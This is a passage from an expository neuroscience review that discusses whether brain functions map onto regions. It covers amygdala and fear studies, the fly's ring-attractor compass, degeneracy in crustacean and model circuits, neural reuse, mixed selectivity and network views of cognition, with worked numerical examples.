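The gas experiment refutes the claim that the amygdala is necessary for every kind of fear. S.M.'s earlier tests support the narrower claim that it is necessary for fear of external threats. In 2011 Feinstein and colleagues had already proposed why amygdala damage might remove one kind of fear and spare another. On their account, S.M. can still see a snake, and her brainstem can still produce a state of fear, but the lesion prevents the sight from triggering that state. Signals from inside the body should reach the brainstem by another route. One of the senior researchers on the gas study nevertheless expected the patients not to panic, because his work in mice had shown that the amygdala itself detects carbon dioxide.

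The refutation depends on how much of the amygdala is missing. *Acceleration of inferred neural responses to oddball targets in an individual with bilateral amygdala lesion compared to healthy controls* reports that B.G.'s basolateral nuclei are completely destroyed but that parts of her central nucleus survive. The disease also gives the brain years to reorganise. The patients show that a brain can produce panic after severe damage to the amygdala, but not how much the amygdala contributes to panic in a healthy person.

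There is also evidence against the narrower claim. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* notes that about half the reported patients with amygdala damage recognise fear in other people normally, and that infant monkeys with amygdala lesions showed more fear than usual when they met other monkeys. The patient finding is easier to explain away, because recognising fear is different from feeling it. However, the twins, A.M. and B.G., did have trouble with one external threat. Healthy people find an angry face in a crowd faster than a happy one, but Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan (2015), in *Impaired threat prioritisation after selective bilateral amygdala lesions*, found that the twins were faster to find the happy face.

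### Ultrasound in healthy people

Researchers can avoid the problem of long-term reorganisation by briefly disturbing a healthy amygdala. Meijer, Carpino and colleagues (2026), in *The human amygdala in threat learning and extinction*, did this with focused ultrasound through the skull. Twenty-five volunteers each saw pictures of four snakes, two of which were paired with a mild shock half the time. The team applied ultrasound with one snake paired with shocks and one safe snake, and played a matching sound without ultrasound with the other two. They measured sweating to see how quickly people learned which snakes were paired with shocks.

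They learned more slowly with ultrasound, especially between the third and fifth presentations, but caught up by the end. They also lost the reaction sooner when the shocks and the ultrasound stopped. Neither effect appeared in 25 other people who received ultrasound to the rear of the hippocampus.

The team described learning with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, in which V is how strongly a person expects a shock and α is the learning rate:

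new V = V + α(outcome − V)

The outcome is 1 for a shock and 0 for no shock. Suppose V starts at 0 and every picture comes with a shock. After four pictures, V is 0.87 for someone with a learning rate (α) of 0.4 and 0.59 for someone with a rate of 0.2. After 15 pictures, V is above 0.96 for both, so a lower learning rate can produce a delay that later disappears. But a lower rate should also make people unlearn more slowly, and these volunteers unlearned faster. Meijer and colleagues therefore suggest that the amygdala puts people into a state in which they learn threats quickly and unlearn them slowly.

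The team had predicted the largest effect late in learning, and they did not directly measure what the ultrasound did to the amygdala. Still, the timing might explain why Miquel Fullana and colleagues found no reliable amygdala activation when they pooled 27 fMRI studies of human threat conditioning in 2016. If the amygdala matters mainly in the first few trials, averaging over a whole session would hide its contribution. The volunteers eventually succeeded, which also fits studies in which animals with amygdala lesions could learn about a threat after longer training.

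### Reward, salience and uncertainty

Neurons in the amygdala also respond to the prospect of reward. *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom of economic choice theory* describes 156 neurons from several nuclei in monkeys that saw pictures predicting rewards. In the basolateral nuclei, one neuron fired more as the reward became more likely, and another fired more as it became larger. The researchers mostly kept neurons that seemed to react to the task, so their sample cannot be used to estimate how common such neurons are.

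Some neurons follow uncertainty. If a reward of size m arrives with probability p and the alternative is nothing, the average reward is pm, while the variance, a measure of risk, is

p(1 − p)m²

The average reward rises with the probability of reward, but risk is greatest when that probability is 0.5, so researchers can tell neural signals for the two apart. In *Dynamic coding and sequential integration of multiple reward attributes by primate amygdala neurons*, 99 of 483 monkey amygdala neurons (20 per cent) tracked risk. The review *The amygdala and the pursuit of future rewards* also links amygdala neurons to planning and economic choices.

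Cells for reward and threat may lie side by side. *Synaptic potentiation of engram cells is necessary and sufficient for context fear memory* compares basolateral neurons that were active while mice explored a box with neurons that were active while mice received shocks in a box. The exploration neurons had more connections to the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward, and fewer to the central nucleus. Strengthening the inputs to only the exploration neurons did not make mice freeze.

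Other researchers think the amygdala detects salience, meaning anything important enough to deserve attention, pleasant or not. This would explain why it responds to both rewards and shocks. S.M. is a difficulty for this idea, because she noticed the snakes and monsters, was fascinated by them and wanted to get closer. A defender could answer that other structures also detect salience.

Electrically stimulating the human amygdala appears to improve memory even when there is no threat. Wahlstrom, Campbell and colleagues (2026) report this effect in *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory for objects but not scenes*. Campbell, Cowan and colleagues (2025) show that amygdala stimulation also changes the firing of individual neurons in *Human single-neuron activity is modulated by intracranial theta burst stimulation of the basolateral amygdala*. Because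 the current can affect distant regions, the memory benefit need not come from processing in the amygdala.

Imaging studies of emotion also have trouble separating fear from other emotions. Penn State's *Amygdala and Fear* notes that both positive and negative emotions activate the amygdala. It describes a 2010 meta-analysis in which Vytal and Hamann examined 83 studies of five emotions and found a recognisable pattern of activity for each, with the amygdala prominent in fear. Two years later, Kristen Lindquist, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues pooled a larger set of studies and found no region that was consistently and specifically active for any single emotion. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an area can be active in most studies of fear and also in many studies of disgust or joy. Reverse inference from amygdala activity to fear is therefore weak.

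### Three views of fear

Adolphs (2013) writes in *The Biology of Fear* that there is no scientific consensus about fear, and that some researchers doubt whether the word applies to animals. Much of the argument about the amygdala depends on whether "fear" means a feeling, a set of defensive reactions, or a state that causes both.

The psychologists Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington take fear to be a state that causes both the behaviour and the feeling, and they put the amygdala at the centre of the system that produces it. On their view, freezing, a racing heart and the words "I'm scared" are all outputs of that system, and none of them measures it perfectly. S.M. fits this view well, since she lacks both the behaviour and the feeling around snakes and monsters, but the gas experiment fits it badly. Fanselow and Pennington could reply that the system extends into the brainstem, where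 suffocation can trigger it without the amygdala. That is plausible, but it would make the amygdala one of several places where the fear system can be triggered, rather than its centre.

Joseph LeDoux, whose experiments helped establish the rat circuit, and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine distinguish defensive reactions from the feeling of fear. In their view, the amygdala and other structures below the cortex control the reactions, while conscious fear depends on cortical networks that also support other conscious experiences. They point out that a threatening picture shown too briefly to see can cause bodily reactions in people who report no fear. They also think this distinction helps explain why drugs that make rats less defensive have often been disappointing as treatments for anxious patients.

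Fanselow and Pennington object that a weak state of fear might be enough to make someone sweat but not enough for them to report it, so a single system could produce sweating without reported fear. They also worry that researchers who treat feelings as the real subject will neglect what they can measure in animals. S.M.'s missing feelings don't show whether there is one system or two, because LeDoux and Pine allow bodily reactions to contribute to conscious fear, and someone who never has those reactions would lack that contribution. A double dissociation under strong threat would be better evidence for two systems. One group of patients would defend themselves normally but feel no fear, and another would feel terrified without the usual reactions.

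Barrett, a psychologist, rejects the search for a fear region. People who are afraid may freeze, run, attack or make jokes, and she thinks the brain builds each instance of fear from components it also uses for other purposes. In the Martinos Center's *It's all in the eyes*, she says that the amygdala is not necessary for experiencing or perceiving fear, and calls it a "context-sensitive sentinel for learning threat and reward". On her account, S.M. has trouble recognising frightened faces because she doesn't look at the eyes. When researchers told her to look at them, she recognised fear normally.

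Barrett's claim about experience is right for suffocation but goes too far for the snakes and the haunted house, unless something other than amygdala damage explains why S.M. showed no fear in those cases. The rodent experiments also show that particular synapses and cell types control particular defences, even though fear as a whole may be varied. Human imaging could easily miss this specialisation. If neurons for threat and reward are mixed together in the same nucleus, a voxel there will respond to both, even if each neuron responds to only one.

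## Small circuits whose wiring is known

Neurons for threat and reward seem to lie side by side in the amygdala, so even a single nucleus may be too large to have just one function. A circuit may be more likely to have one, since it includes only the neurons whose connections carry out an operation. This idea is easiest to test in circuits where researchers know nearly every neuron and connection. Two of the best understood are the compass circuit in the fruit fly's brain and a cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters.

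### The fly's compass

A fly can keep track of which way it is facing even in the dark. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) investigated how in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*. They fixed flies' heads in place, let them walk on a floating ball, and rotated a virtual scene to match their turns. They recorded from compass neurons (EPG neurons), each of which has its input branches in one wedge of the doughnut-shaped ellipsoid body.

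Only one stretch of the ring was active at a time. This bump of activity was a little over 80 degrees wide and moved round the ring as the fly turned. A scene with many features still produced a single bump of about the same width, so the bump was not a picture of the scene. In darkness the bump kept following the fly's turns, though errors built up. When the fly stood still, the bump's position sometimes persisted for more than 30 seconds.

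The same wedge could stand for different directions in different flies, so no wedge has a fixed label such as "facing the stripe". In all the flies, though, neighbouring wedges stood for neighbouring directions.

### Holding and moving the bump

Theorists had already proposed a circuit that would behave like this, called the ring attractor. In this circuit, neurons with similar preferred directions excite one another, which keeps the bump going without input, while those with different preferred directions inhibit one another, which prevents a second bump.

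Six neurons are enough to show how it works. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, analysed small rings in which the connection between two neurons depends only on the angle d between their preferred directions. One version of their model has

weight = (4 cos d − 1) ÷ 6

Each neuron then excites itself with a weight of 1/2 and its neighbours with 1/6. It inhibits the neurons 120 degrees away with a weight of −1/2 and the one opposite with −5/6. Suppose each neuron also receives a constant input of 2, and that its activity at the next step is its total input, or zero if the total is negative. If the bump is centred on 120 degrees, with activities of 3, 6 and 3, the middle neuron receives

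(6 × 1/2) + (3 × 1/6) + (3 × 1/6) + 2 = 6

so it stays at 6. The same sum gives 3 for each of its neighbours and a negative number for the rest, so the bump maintains itself.

Now let a turn add 1 to the input on one side of the bump and take 1 away on the other. Each such push moves the bump by about 10 degrees:

| | 0° | 60° | 120° | 180° | 240° | 300° | Centre of bump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
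| Start | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 120° |
| After 1 push | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 131° |
| After 3 pushes | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 150° |
| After 6 pushes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 180° |

The bump stays where it is when the pushes stop, but this depends on precise tuning. If every weight were 1 per cent weaker, the difference between the two sides of the bump would shrink by 1 per cent at each step, losing a third of its size after 40 steps, and the bump would slide back towards the nearest neuron's preferred direction. Noorman and colleagues found that a six-neuron ring can hold a bump at any angle only at three particular strengths of local excitation. Yet when they imaged flies in darkness, they saw no sign of the bump drifting towards a few favoured directions.

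### Testing the ring

Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used light to make compass neurons fire at a chosen place on the ring. A new bump of activity formed there and the old one faded. When the light went off, the new bump remained at a natural size and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted gradually. It did not jump to a distant place, as it sometimes should have if the neurons were simply competing to be the most active.

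The experiment also shows that compass neurons help generate the heading signal rather than merely copying it from elsewhere, which recordings alone could not have established. But the false bump did not significantly disturb the tethered flies' behaviour, so the experiment reveals little about how a fly uses the signal.

Kim and colleagues then compared two ring models. In one, the influence between neurons varies as a cosine across the whole ring, as in the six-neuron example. In the other, neurons excite only their close neighbours and inhibit all the others equally. In the cosine model, the bump needs a stronger stimulus to jump 180 degrees than to jump 90 degrees. In the experiment, the laser power needed for the two jumps did not differ significantly, which fits the model with narrow excitation. The estimated strength of the stimulus also matched that model.

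A second group of cells, the shift neurons (P-EN neurons), moves the bump. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, describe how this works when a fly turns left:

1. Compass neurons carry the bump to the protocerebral bridge, a structure shaped like a handlebar, where it appears once on each side.
2. There they excite the shift neurons at the matching positions.
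3. The left turn makes shift neurons on the left side more active and those on the right less active.
4. Shift neurons on the left send their output back to the ring slightly clockwise of where the signal came from, and those on the right send it slightly anticlockwise.
5. The extra excitation therefore arrives on the clockwise side of the bump and pulls it that way.

*A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017) reports that stimulating shift neurons moved the heading signal predictably and that flies needed these cells to track their heading properly in the dark.

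### What the connectome changed

Researchers had inferred many of these connections from where neurons' branches overlapped under a light microscope. In *The neuroanatomical ultrastructure and function of a biological ring attractor* (2020), Turner-Evans, Jensen and colleagues traced the synapses in electron microscope images and found the main parts of the model. Compass neurons in the same wedge connect to one another. Δ7 neurons connect to compass neurons and probably inhibit those far from the bump, since Δ7 activity peaks on the side of the ring opposite the bump. When the team blocked the compass neurons' output, the bump collapsed.

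However, the fly's circuit is more complicated than the model. Local excitation and inhibition each seem to come from several cell types. Many neurons also send and receive signals at the same place, forming tiny loops that nobody had predicted. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (2021) found consistent connections all the way round the ring, plus two cell types that occur only at the network's edges and may join its ends.

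The fly's compass is a strong case for mapping functions onto circuits. Compass neurons are active while the fly keeps its heading, the bump of activity depends on their output, stimulating them changes the signal, and researchers can state the computation. No single region does all this, because the circuit runs through both the ellipsoid body and the protocerebral bridge. The fly has these separate structures, but in zebrafish the Bernstein Network (2026) describes three functional rings hidden within one anatomical scaffold.

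Two circuits can perform the same function without being wired identically. In *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020) modelled the compass circuits of flies and locusts, which have different connections. Both models worked as ring attractors, but the fly model responded faster and the locust model tolerated more noise.

### One wiring diagram, several rhythms

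The stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters has only about 30 neurons, and researchers have known their connections for decades. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, which repeats about every one and a half seconds in lobsters. Three pacemaker neurons fire together in a burst and inhibit the others. When the burst ends, a neuron called LP recovers from the inhibition and fires, followed by a group called PY.

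Modulators such as dopamine and serotonin can change this rhythm without changing which neurons connect, by altering how excitable the neurons are and how strongly the synapses act. Some neurons can leave the pyloric rhythm and join a slower one that drives the stomach's teeth, so a neuron does not always belong to the same circuit.

Simulations by Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) show how much excitability matters. The researchers compared five model circuits with identical synapses but different neurons. One produced the normal sequence. In the others, LP fired continuously while the other neurons were silent, the bursts were irregular, PY fired only on every second cycle, or LP and PY fired in the wrong order. These circuits could not have been told apart from a wiring diagram alone, even one that gave the strength of every synapse.

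### Twenty million model circuits

Prinz and colleagues mainly wanted to know the reverse, whether different settings could produce the same rhythm. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons, with five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Each of the seven synapses had five or six possible strengths, from zero to one strong enough to almost completely control the receiving cell. The number of combinations is

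(5 × 5 × 6) × (5⁴ × 6³) = 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000

The team simulated every circuit, and the neurons fired in the right order in 4,047,375 of them, or 20 per cent. The team then measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst, and kept the circuits that fell within the normal range on every feature. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of all those simulated. They still included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses still covered the full range of strengths. The seventh, from LP to PY, was nearly always weak, as it is in real animals.

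This is another form of degeneracy, but it does not necessarily protect an animal from damage the way a spare part would. Each lobster has only one of the possible combinations, and losing its pacemaker neurons would end the three-part rhythm whichever combination it has.

Degeneracy also makes averages misleading. Suppose a rhythm needs two settings whose product is 12. One animal has 2 and 6, and another has 6 and 2. The average of each setting is 4, which gives a product of 16, so a circuit built from the averages would fail to produce the rhythm even though both animals are healthy.

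The simulations show that such variety is possible, but they don't show that lobsters have it. *Models Wagging the Dog*, by Nowotny and Rabinovich, questioned whether a database of models can settle the matter. Prinz and colleagues themselves noted that fewer circuits might pass if each also had to work properly under different modulators. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) reached a similar result by evolving model circuits with closely matched rhythms. Even so, 7 of the circuits' 15 settings varied across more than 94 per cent of the allowed range.

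Hidden differences of this kind can matter when conditions change. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) points out that disturbing some seemingly identical circuits can reveal differences between them.

### Predicting activity from a connectome

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists can identify each one and have long known how they connect. But *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) notes that each recording covers only some of the neurons, so its model of the worm's movement relies on the relationship between neural activity and behaviour. Neurons can also influence cells they do not touch by releasing chemicals that diffuse through the tissue. A wiring diagram leaves out these signals, as well as how excitable each cell is and how fast it responds.

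One way to estimate a circuit's unknown settings is to assume what the circuit is for. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network with the fly's wiring and trained the unknown settings until it could detect motion. According to Janelia's *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome*, the network predicted the activity of 64 types of neuron and reproduced the results of more than two dozen earlier studies.

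But the wiring and the task together did not fully determine how cells in the networks responded. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, points out that one cell type preferred different directions of motion in two groups of these trained networks, even though the groups' average errors on the task were almost identical, at 5.297 and 5.316.

The compass is a harder test because a ring attractor needs precise tuning. In *From Synapses to Dynamics*, Duan, Dong and Fiete (2025) built a network from the fly's measured connections and adjusted settings only for whole cell types. The network held a heading and accurately tracked a range of turning speeds, although the fly's wiring is much less regular than an ideal ring.

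Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, found that network settings trained with one connectome did not work with another. They trained networks using the compass wiring of four flies, and most learned to hold a heading with an error of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees. Changing all the weights by 1 per cent raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. When they moved a network's settings to another fly's wiring, the median error was 82 to 92 degrees, about what guessing would give.

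Some of the differences between connectomes come from measurement. Using a different program to detect synapses in the same fly changed the wiring map about 80 per cent as much as switching between the two most similar flies. Yad and Nabila also trained networks with added noise, which made them more robust but less precise, and then readjusted about 30 settings for each new connectome. The median error fell to 8 degrees when the connectomes differed only in how weak connections were filtered, but was still 57 degrees when the new connectome came from a different fly.

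Given degeneracy, we would expect these failures, since settings that suit one animal's wiring may not suit another's. The failures also suggest that the models lack something. A living fly's synapses probably change by more than 1 per cent, so its brain probably keeps retuning the circuit or tolerates errors that the trained networks do not.

Liu examined the related problem of how to tell whether the real wiring matters. Researchers often adjust a model's unknown settings until the real wiring works, then use the same settings for shuffled wiring, which puts the shuffled version at a disadvantage. Liu also tuned each version separately and, where data allowed, permitted only settings consistent with measurements from real flies. In every test Liu ran on the compass's orderly layout, the model could not keep a lasting bump without it.

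A claimed advantage for the real wiring of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning smells, did not hold up. A model with the real wiring from Kenyon cells to output neurons was 0.09 more accurate than one with shuffled wiring when each had its own best settings, but 0.09 less accurate when the settings had to be realistic. The result depended on which types of Kenyon cell were active. With the mix of active cells that imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring could not learn at all. Real flies do learn smells, so this failure must come from the model rather than the fly's wiring.

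## Regions with many functions and functions with many regions

Neurons in the crab's stomach circuit can leave one rhythm and join another, and circuits with very different settings can produce the same rhythm. Some neuroscientists think that whole regions of the human brain behave in both ways. If they are right, no one-to-one map of functions onto regions will work, however good the data become.

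### Neural reuse

In *Neural reuse*, the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson (2010) argues that new mental abilities mostly evolved when existing circuits took on additional uses. He distinguishes a region's "working", the basic operation it performs, from its "uses", the tasks that draw on that operation. His main evidence comes from 1,469 fMRI experiments in 11 domains, including vision, language, emotion, reasoning and action. A typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the 11 domains.

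Anderson and Pessoa (2011), in *Quantifying the diversity of neural activations in individual brain regions*, scored regions by how evenly their activations were spread across the 11 domains. If pᵢ is the share that comes from domain i, their score is equivalent to

diversity = 1 − √[(Σpᵢ² − 1/11) ÷ (1 − 1/11)]

A region active in only one domain scores 0, and a region equally active in all 11 scores 1. An even split across six domains gives 0.71. The average score was 0.70 for 78 large regions and 0.52 for 595 small ones. Only two small regions scored 0, and both were active only when people performed actions. One was in the ridge that contains the motor cortex, and the other was in the ridge behind it, which contains the touch cortex.

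Small regions may score lower because finer maps reveal more specialisation, or because each region had few experiments. The average was about 11, and a region with five experiments cannot be recorded as active in more than five domains. The score also ignores how strong each response was, so a region that responds strongly to language and weakly to everything else can look versatile.

Anderson also predicted that older regions would serve more functions, because they have been available for reuse for longer, and that newer functions would draw on more scattered regions. He treated regions further back in the brain as older, which he admits is an oversimplification. Regions further forward did serve fewer domains, but position accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation. Language used the most scattered regions and attention the least scattered. Anderson takes the scatter as a sign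 that each circuit performs a fairly fixed operation. If any circuit could do any job, a new function could use neighbouring circuits and save wiring.

### Is the overlap real?

Defenders of localisation reply that averaging across people can create overlap that no individual brain has. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* notes this risk for the frontal and temporal language regions. Anderson and Pessoa's most versatile small region, active in eight domains, was in the left pars triangularis. This roughly corresponds to area 45, part of Broca's area, where language and multiple-demand tissue lie side by side. *The Domain-General Multiple Demand Network Is More Active in Early Balanced Bilinguals* points out that scanning more people does not solve the problem, because the brains still do not line up.

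Some functions still overlap in individual brains, as in the multiple-demand network. *Convergent and selective representations of pain, appetitive processes, aversive processes* distinguishes zones of the insula that respond across domains from zones that respond more strongly to one domain. Better data will probably separate some of the functions that now appear to overlap, but not all of them.

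Another reply is that a region may perform one operation that many tasks need. Anderson and Pessoa accept that their data are compatible with this. Anderson's idea of a "working" is also a form of localisation, but of operations instead of whole abilities. Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2012), in *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, looked for such an operation in a small patch of the left frontal lobe that is active both when people keep track of their fingers and when they handle numbers. They searched 2,603 imaging studies and found 80 tasks that activated the patch, 60 of them in the broad domain of cognition. Many of the tasks required people to put items in order, generate them or hold back a response. The researchers suggested that one common requirement was storing items in order.

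They inferred this operation from tasks already known to activate the patch, so the inference needs testing on new tasks. If it is correct, a task that requires ordering should activate the patch more than a matched task that does not, whatever the subject matter.

Some of the activations may also be side effects, just as some of the choice signals in the International Brain Laboratory's mouse recordings may be copies. *From Action to Cognition*, which favours neural reuse, acknowledges this difficulty.

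Some causal evidence supports reuse. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* describes an experiment by Lotfi Merabet and colleagues in which sighted people wore blindfolds and spent five days learning braille. Disrupting their visual cortex with magnetic pulses through the skull then interfered with their sense of touch. The visual cortex can therefore contribute to a second sense, at least after unusual training.

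### When either of two systems will do

Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued in the early 2000s that degeneracy is common in the human brain. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, researchers had hoped to find the regions necessary for a task by studying people with brain damage, and the regions sufficient for it by scanning healthy people. Degeneracy undermines this plan because if two regions are interchangeable, neither is necessary, as with the lift's two controllers.

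*Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* explains, for example, that people can read a word aloud by recognising it whole or by working out its sound from its spelling. Someone who loses the ability to recognise whole words can still sound out "mint". A doctor who tested only regular words like this might conclude that the damaged system had nothing to do with reading. Irregular words such as "yacht" would reveal the loss, because spelling rules give the wrong pronunciation. The two systems can replace each other for some words but not for others, so whether a function is degenerate depends partly on how broadly we define it.

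Healthy people may also read in different ways. *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* describes a study by Ferath Kherif and colleagues that found four patterns of brain activity among people reading words aloud. All the groups used the motor cortex and an area probably involved in recognising words, but their frontal activity differed. The groups performed equally well on a range of verbal tests. This fits degeneracy, although some of the extra activity may have been unnecessary.

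A region that can replace another can also have other functions. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* gives the example of lifting a cup. Either hand can do it, so a person who injures one hand can still lift the cup, but using both hands at once would be redundant. The second hand is also used for many other tasks.

If a patient recovers a lost function because a healthy region takes it over, we might expect that region's original function to suffer. According to the 2022 review on context-sensitive explanation, few such losses seem to have been reported. One explanation is that the region could already support both functions, although clinicians might also have missed small losses.

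### Neurons that respond to combinations

Simple labels can also fail for single neurons. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to several features of a task at once. Such a neuron might fire for a square only when a light is on. These responses can simplify the computations that other neurons perform.

Suppose a monkey must press a lever for a square when the light is off, and for a circle when the light is on. Let x be 1 if a "square" neuron fires and y be 1 if a "light" neuron fires. A readout neuron adds these signals, with weights w₁ and w₂, and triggers a press if the total exceeds a threshold θ. To get every case right, it needs

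- w₁ > θ (square, light off)
- w₂ > θ (circle, light on)
- 0 ≤ θ (circle, light off)
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ (square, light on)

The first two conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

Now add a neuron z that fires only for a square with the light on. The readout neuron can then use x + y − 2z with a threshold of 0.5:

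| Situation | x | y | z | x + y − 2z | Press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, light off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Circle, light on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Circle, light off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Square, light on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

There are 16 ways to assign "press" or "don't press" to these four situations. The readout neuron can learn 14 of them from x and y alone, and all 16 if it also receives z. A neuron that only added x and y would not help, because the readout neuron can already add them itself.

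The advantage grows quickly with the number of situations. In one experiment, monkeys remembered two objects and their order for one of two kinds of memory test, which gave 24 situations. There are 2²⁴ ways to divide these into two groups, or about 16.8 million, and a simple readout of prefrontal activity could in principle make all of them. With simulated neurons that each responded to only one feature, it could make fewer than 256. Reaching the full number took more than the 237 neurons the researchers had recorded, so they generated additional ones with similar responses. The real neurons also supported fewer divisions when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests, but does not prove, that mixed responses matter for behaviour.

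*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed selectivity also makes signals more resistant to noise, so it may be useful even when a task does not require combinations. But *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that some prefrontal neurons in monkeys were specialised, responding only to number or only to the decision, while others responded to combinations.

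These findings are evidence against giving every neuron its own label, but the region could still have a function, such as providing combinations that other regions can use.

### Changing coalitions of regions

If a region's contribution depends on what other regions are doing, it may be a mistake to assign functions to individual regions. In *Understanding brain networks and brain organization*, Pessoa (2014) argues that neuroscientists should study networks instead, though he does not think this will solve every problem. On this view, a function belongs to a network of regions, and the same region can be part of different networks.

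*Allocating structure to function* describes an early example in which an area in the temporal lobe and one in the prefrontal cortex were both involved in identifying faces and in directing attention to a place. A parietal area interacted strongly with the temporal area during the face task, but more with the prefrontal area during the attention task.

Anderson and Penner-Wilger looked for the same pattern across ten domains. They counted two regions as partners if both were active in the same experiments more often than expected from how often each was active separately. For each pair of domains they calculated

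overlap = 2 × number shared ÷ (number in domain 1 + number in domain 2)

Different domains shared more regions than expected by chance (an average overlap of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for random networks of the same size) but fewer partnerships (0.09, compared with 0.14), as the coalition view predicts. Coarse regions could produce the same result, though. If one "region" contains a language patch and an attention patch, its partners will change with the task because each task activates a different patch.

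Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024), in *The tip of the iceberg*, argue that standard methods make brain activity look more localised than it is. Suppose the average response is 1 standard deviation (measured across people) in one region and 0.2 in another. With n people, the test statistic for each region is roughly that number times √n. With 20 people, the statistics are about 4.5 and 0.9, so only the first region passes a threshold of 3.1. With 400 people, the weaker region's statistic is 4, so it appears on the map too.

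A localisationist can accept this and still point out that the first region's response is five times as strong. A statistically significant effect may not matter for the task. Noble and colleagues also expect some specialisation, especially for the senses and for urgent reactions.

The strongest claims of the network view concern how context changes a region's responses. The 2022 review cites an experiment by Tolga Çukur and colleagues in which people watched videos while looking for either humans or vehicles. Responses in almost every region of cortex shifted towards the category people were looking for. The review takes such results as evidence that regions have no fixed tuning, but a region could also be performing the same operation throughout, on whatever the person was attending to.

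The network view also affects how researchers should compare people. McIntosh (2026), in *Commentary on Ooi et al. 2025*, welcomes evidence that longer scans make links between brain connectivity and behaviour more reliable, but argues that averaging over a longer scan still treats connectivity as a fixed trait, like height, and hides how the brain moves between states. He also notes that models using many connections predict behaviour better than single connections do, and attributes this to the phenomena being distributed. He may be right, but combining many noisy measurements of one local signal would also improve prediction.

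### Are "memory" and "attention" the right things to map?

Anderson's 11 domains are ordinary psychological categories. If "attention" covers several unrelated processes, or if one process contributes to both attention and memory, a region may look versatile even though it does only one thing. Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, compare this problem to the old classification of whales as fish, which was based on how whales live and did not match their ancestry.

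Visual illusions show how a category can mislead. Researchers group them by what they distort, such as size or contrast, but people who are easily fooled by one illusion in a group are not much more likely to be fooled by the others. So there may be no general susceptibility to size illusions for a brain measure to explain. Researchers had reported that people with a smaller primary visual cortex saw stronger size illusions, but Jastrzębowska and colleagues could not reproduce the result.

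Neuroscientists disagree about how to find better categories of cognitive function. György Buzsáki recommends starting with brain mechanisms and asking what behaviour each one supports. David Poeppel and Federico Adolfi think researchers should use findings about behaviour and findings about the brain to correct each other.

New categories would not necessarily restore a one-to-one map. *A neuro-synthesis of psychological constructs relevant to posttraumatic stress disorder* found that parts of the amygdala and prefrontal cortex were prominent in several groups of psychological concepts. It suggests that these regions may be flexible hubs, or that the groups may share a dimension such as arousal. The overlap alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Researchers could make one-to-one mapping true by definition if they invented a category for each region, so a new category should predict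 results that were not used to define it.

### Could the mapping be too complex to find?

Ozkirli and colleagues argue that some mappings may be impossible to discover even with good categories and no degeneracy. They imagine an animal that lifts its right limb when it sees red and its left limb when it sees green. Its brain has 60 neurons, each either on or off, and they form a new pattern each time the animal sees a colour. The pattern across all 60 neurons always determines the movement, but no smaller group carries any information about the colour.

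An example with three neurons shows how this is possible. Suppose the animal sees red whenever an odd number of them are on. Knowing the state of any two neurons doesn't reveal whether the animal sees red, because the third can make the total odd or even. With 60 neurons there are 2⁶⁰ patterns, about 10¹⁸, more than the number of seconds since the Big Bang, so researchers could never record them all.

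A large number of patterns does not by itself make a rule undiscoverable. If researchers guessed that the rule concerned odd and even numbers, they could solve simultaneous equations to work out which neurons mattered from about 60 suitable recordings. The argument requires a more complicated rule, like those used in encryption. Ozkirli and colleagues base their argument on the assumption that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Secure encryption requires a stronger assumption, because its problems must be hard in typical cases, not only in the worst ones.

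Their real example is Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder. The number of repeats of a short genetic sequence predicts how early patients die, but researchers cannot reliably predict this from the affected brain tissue. This may be because of complexity, or because researchers have not yet measured the right thing.

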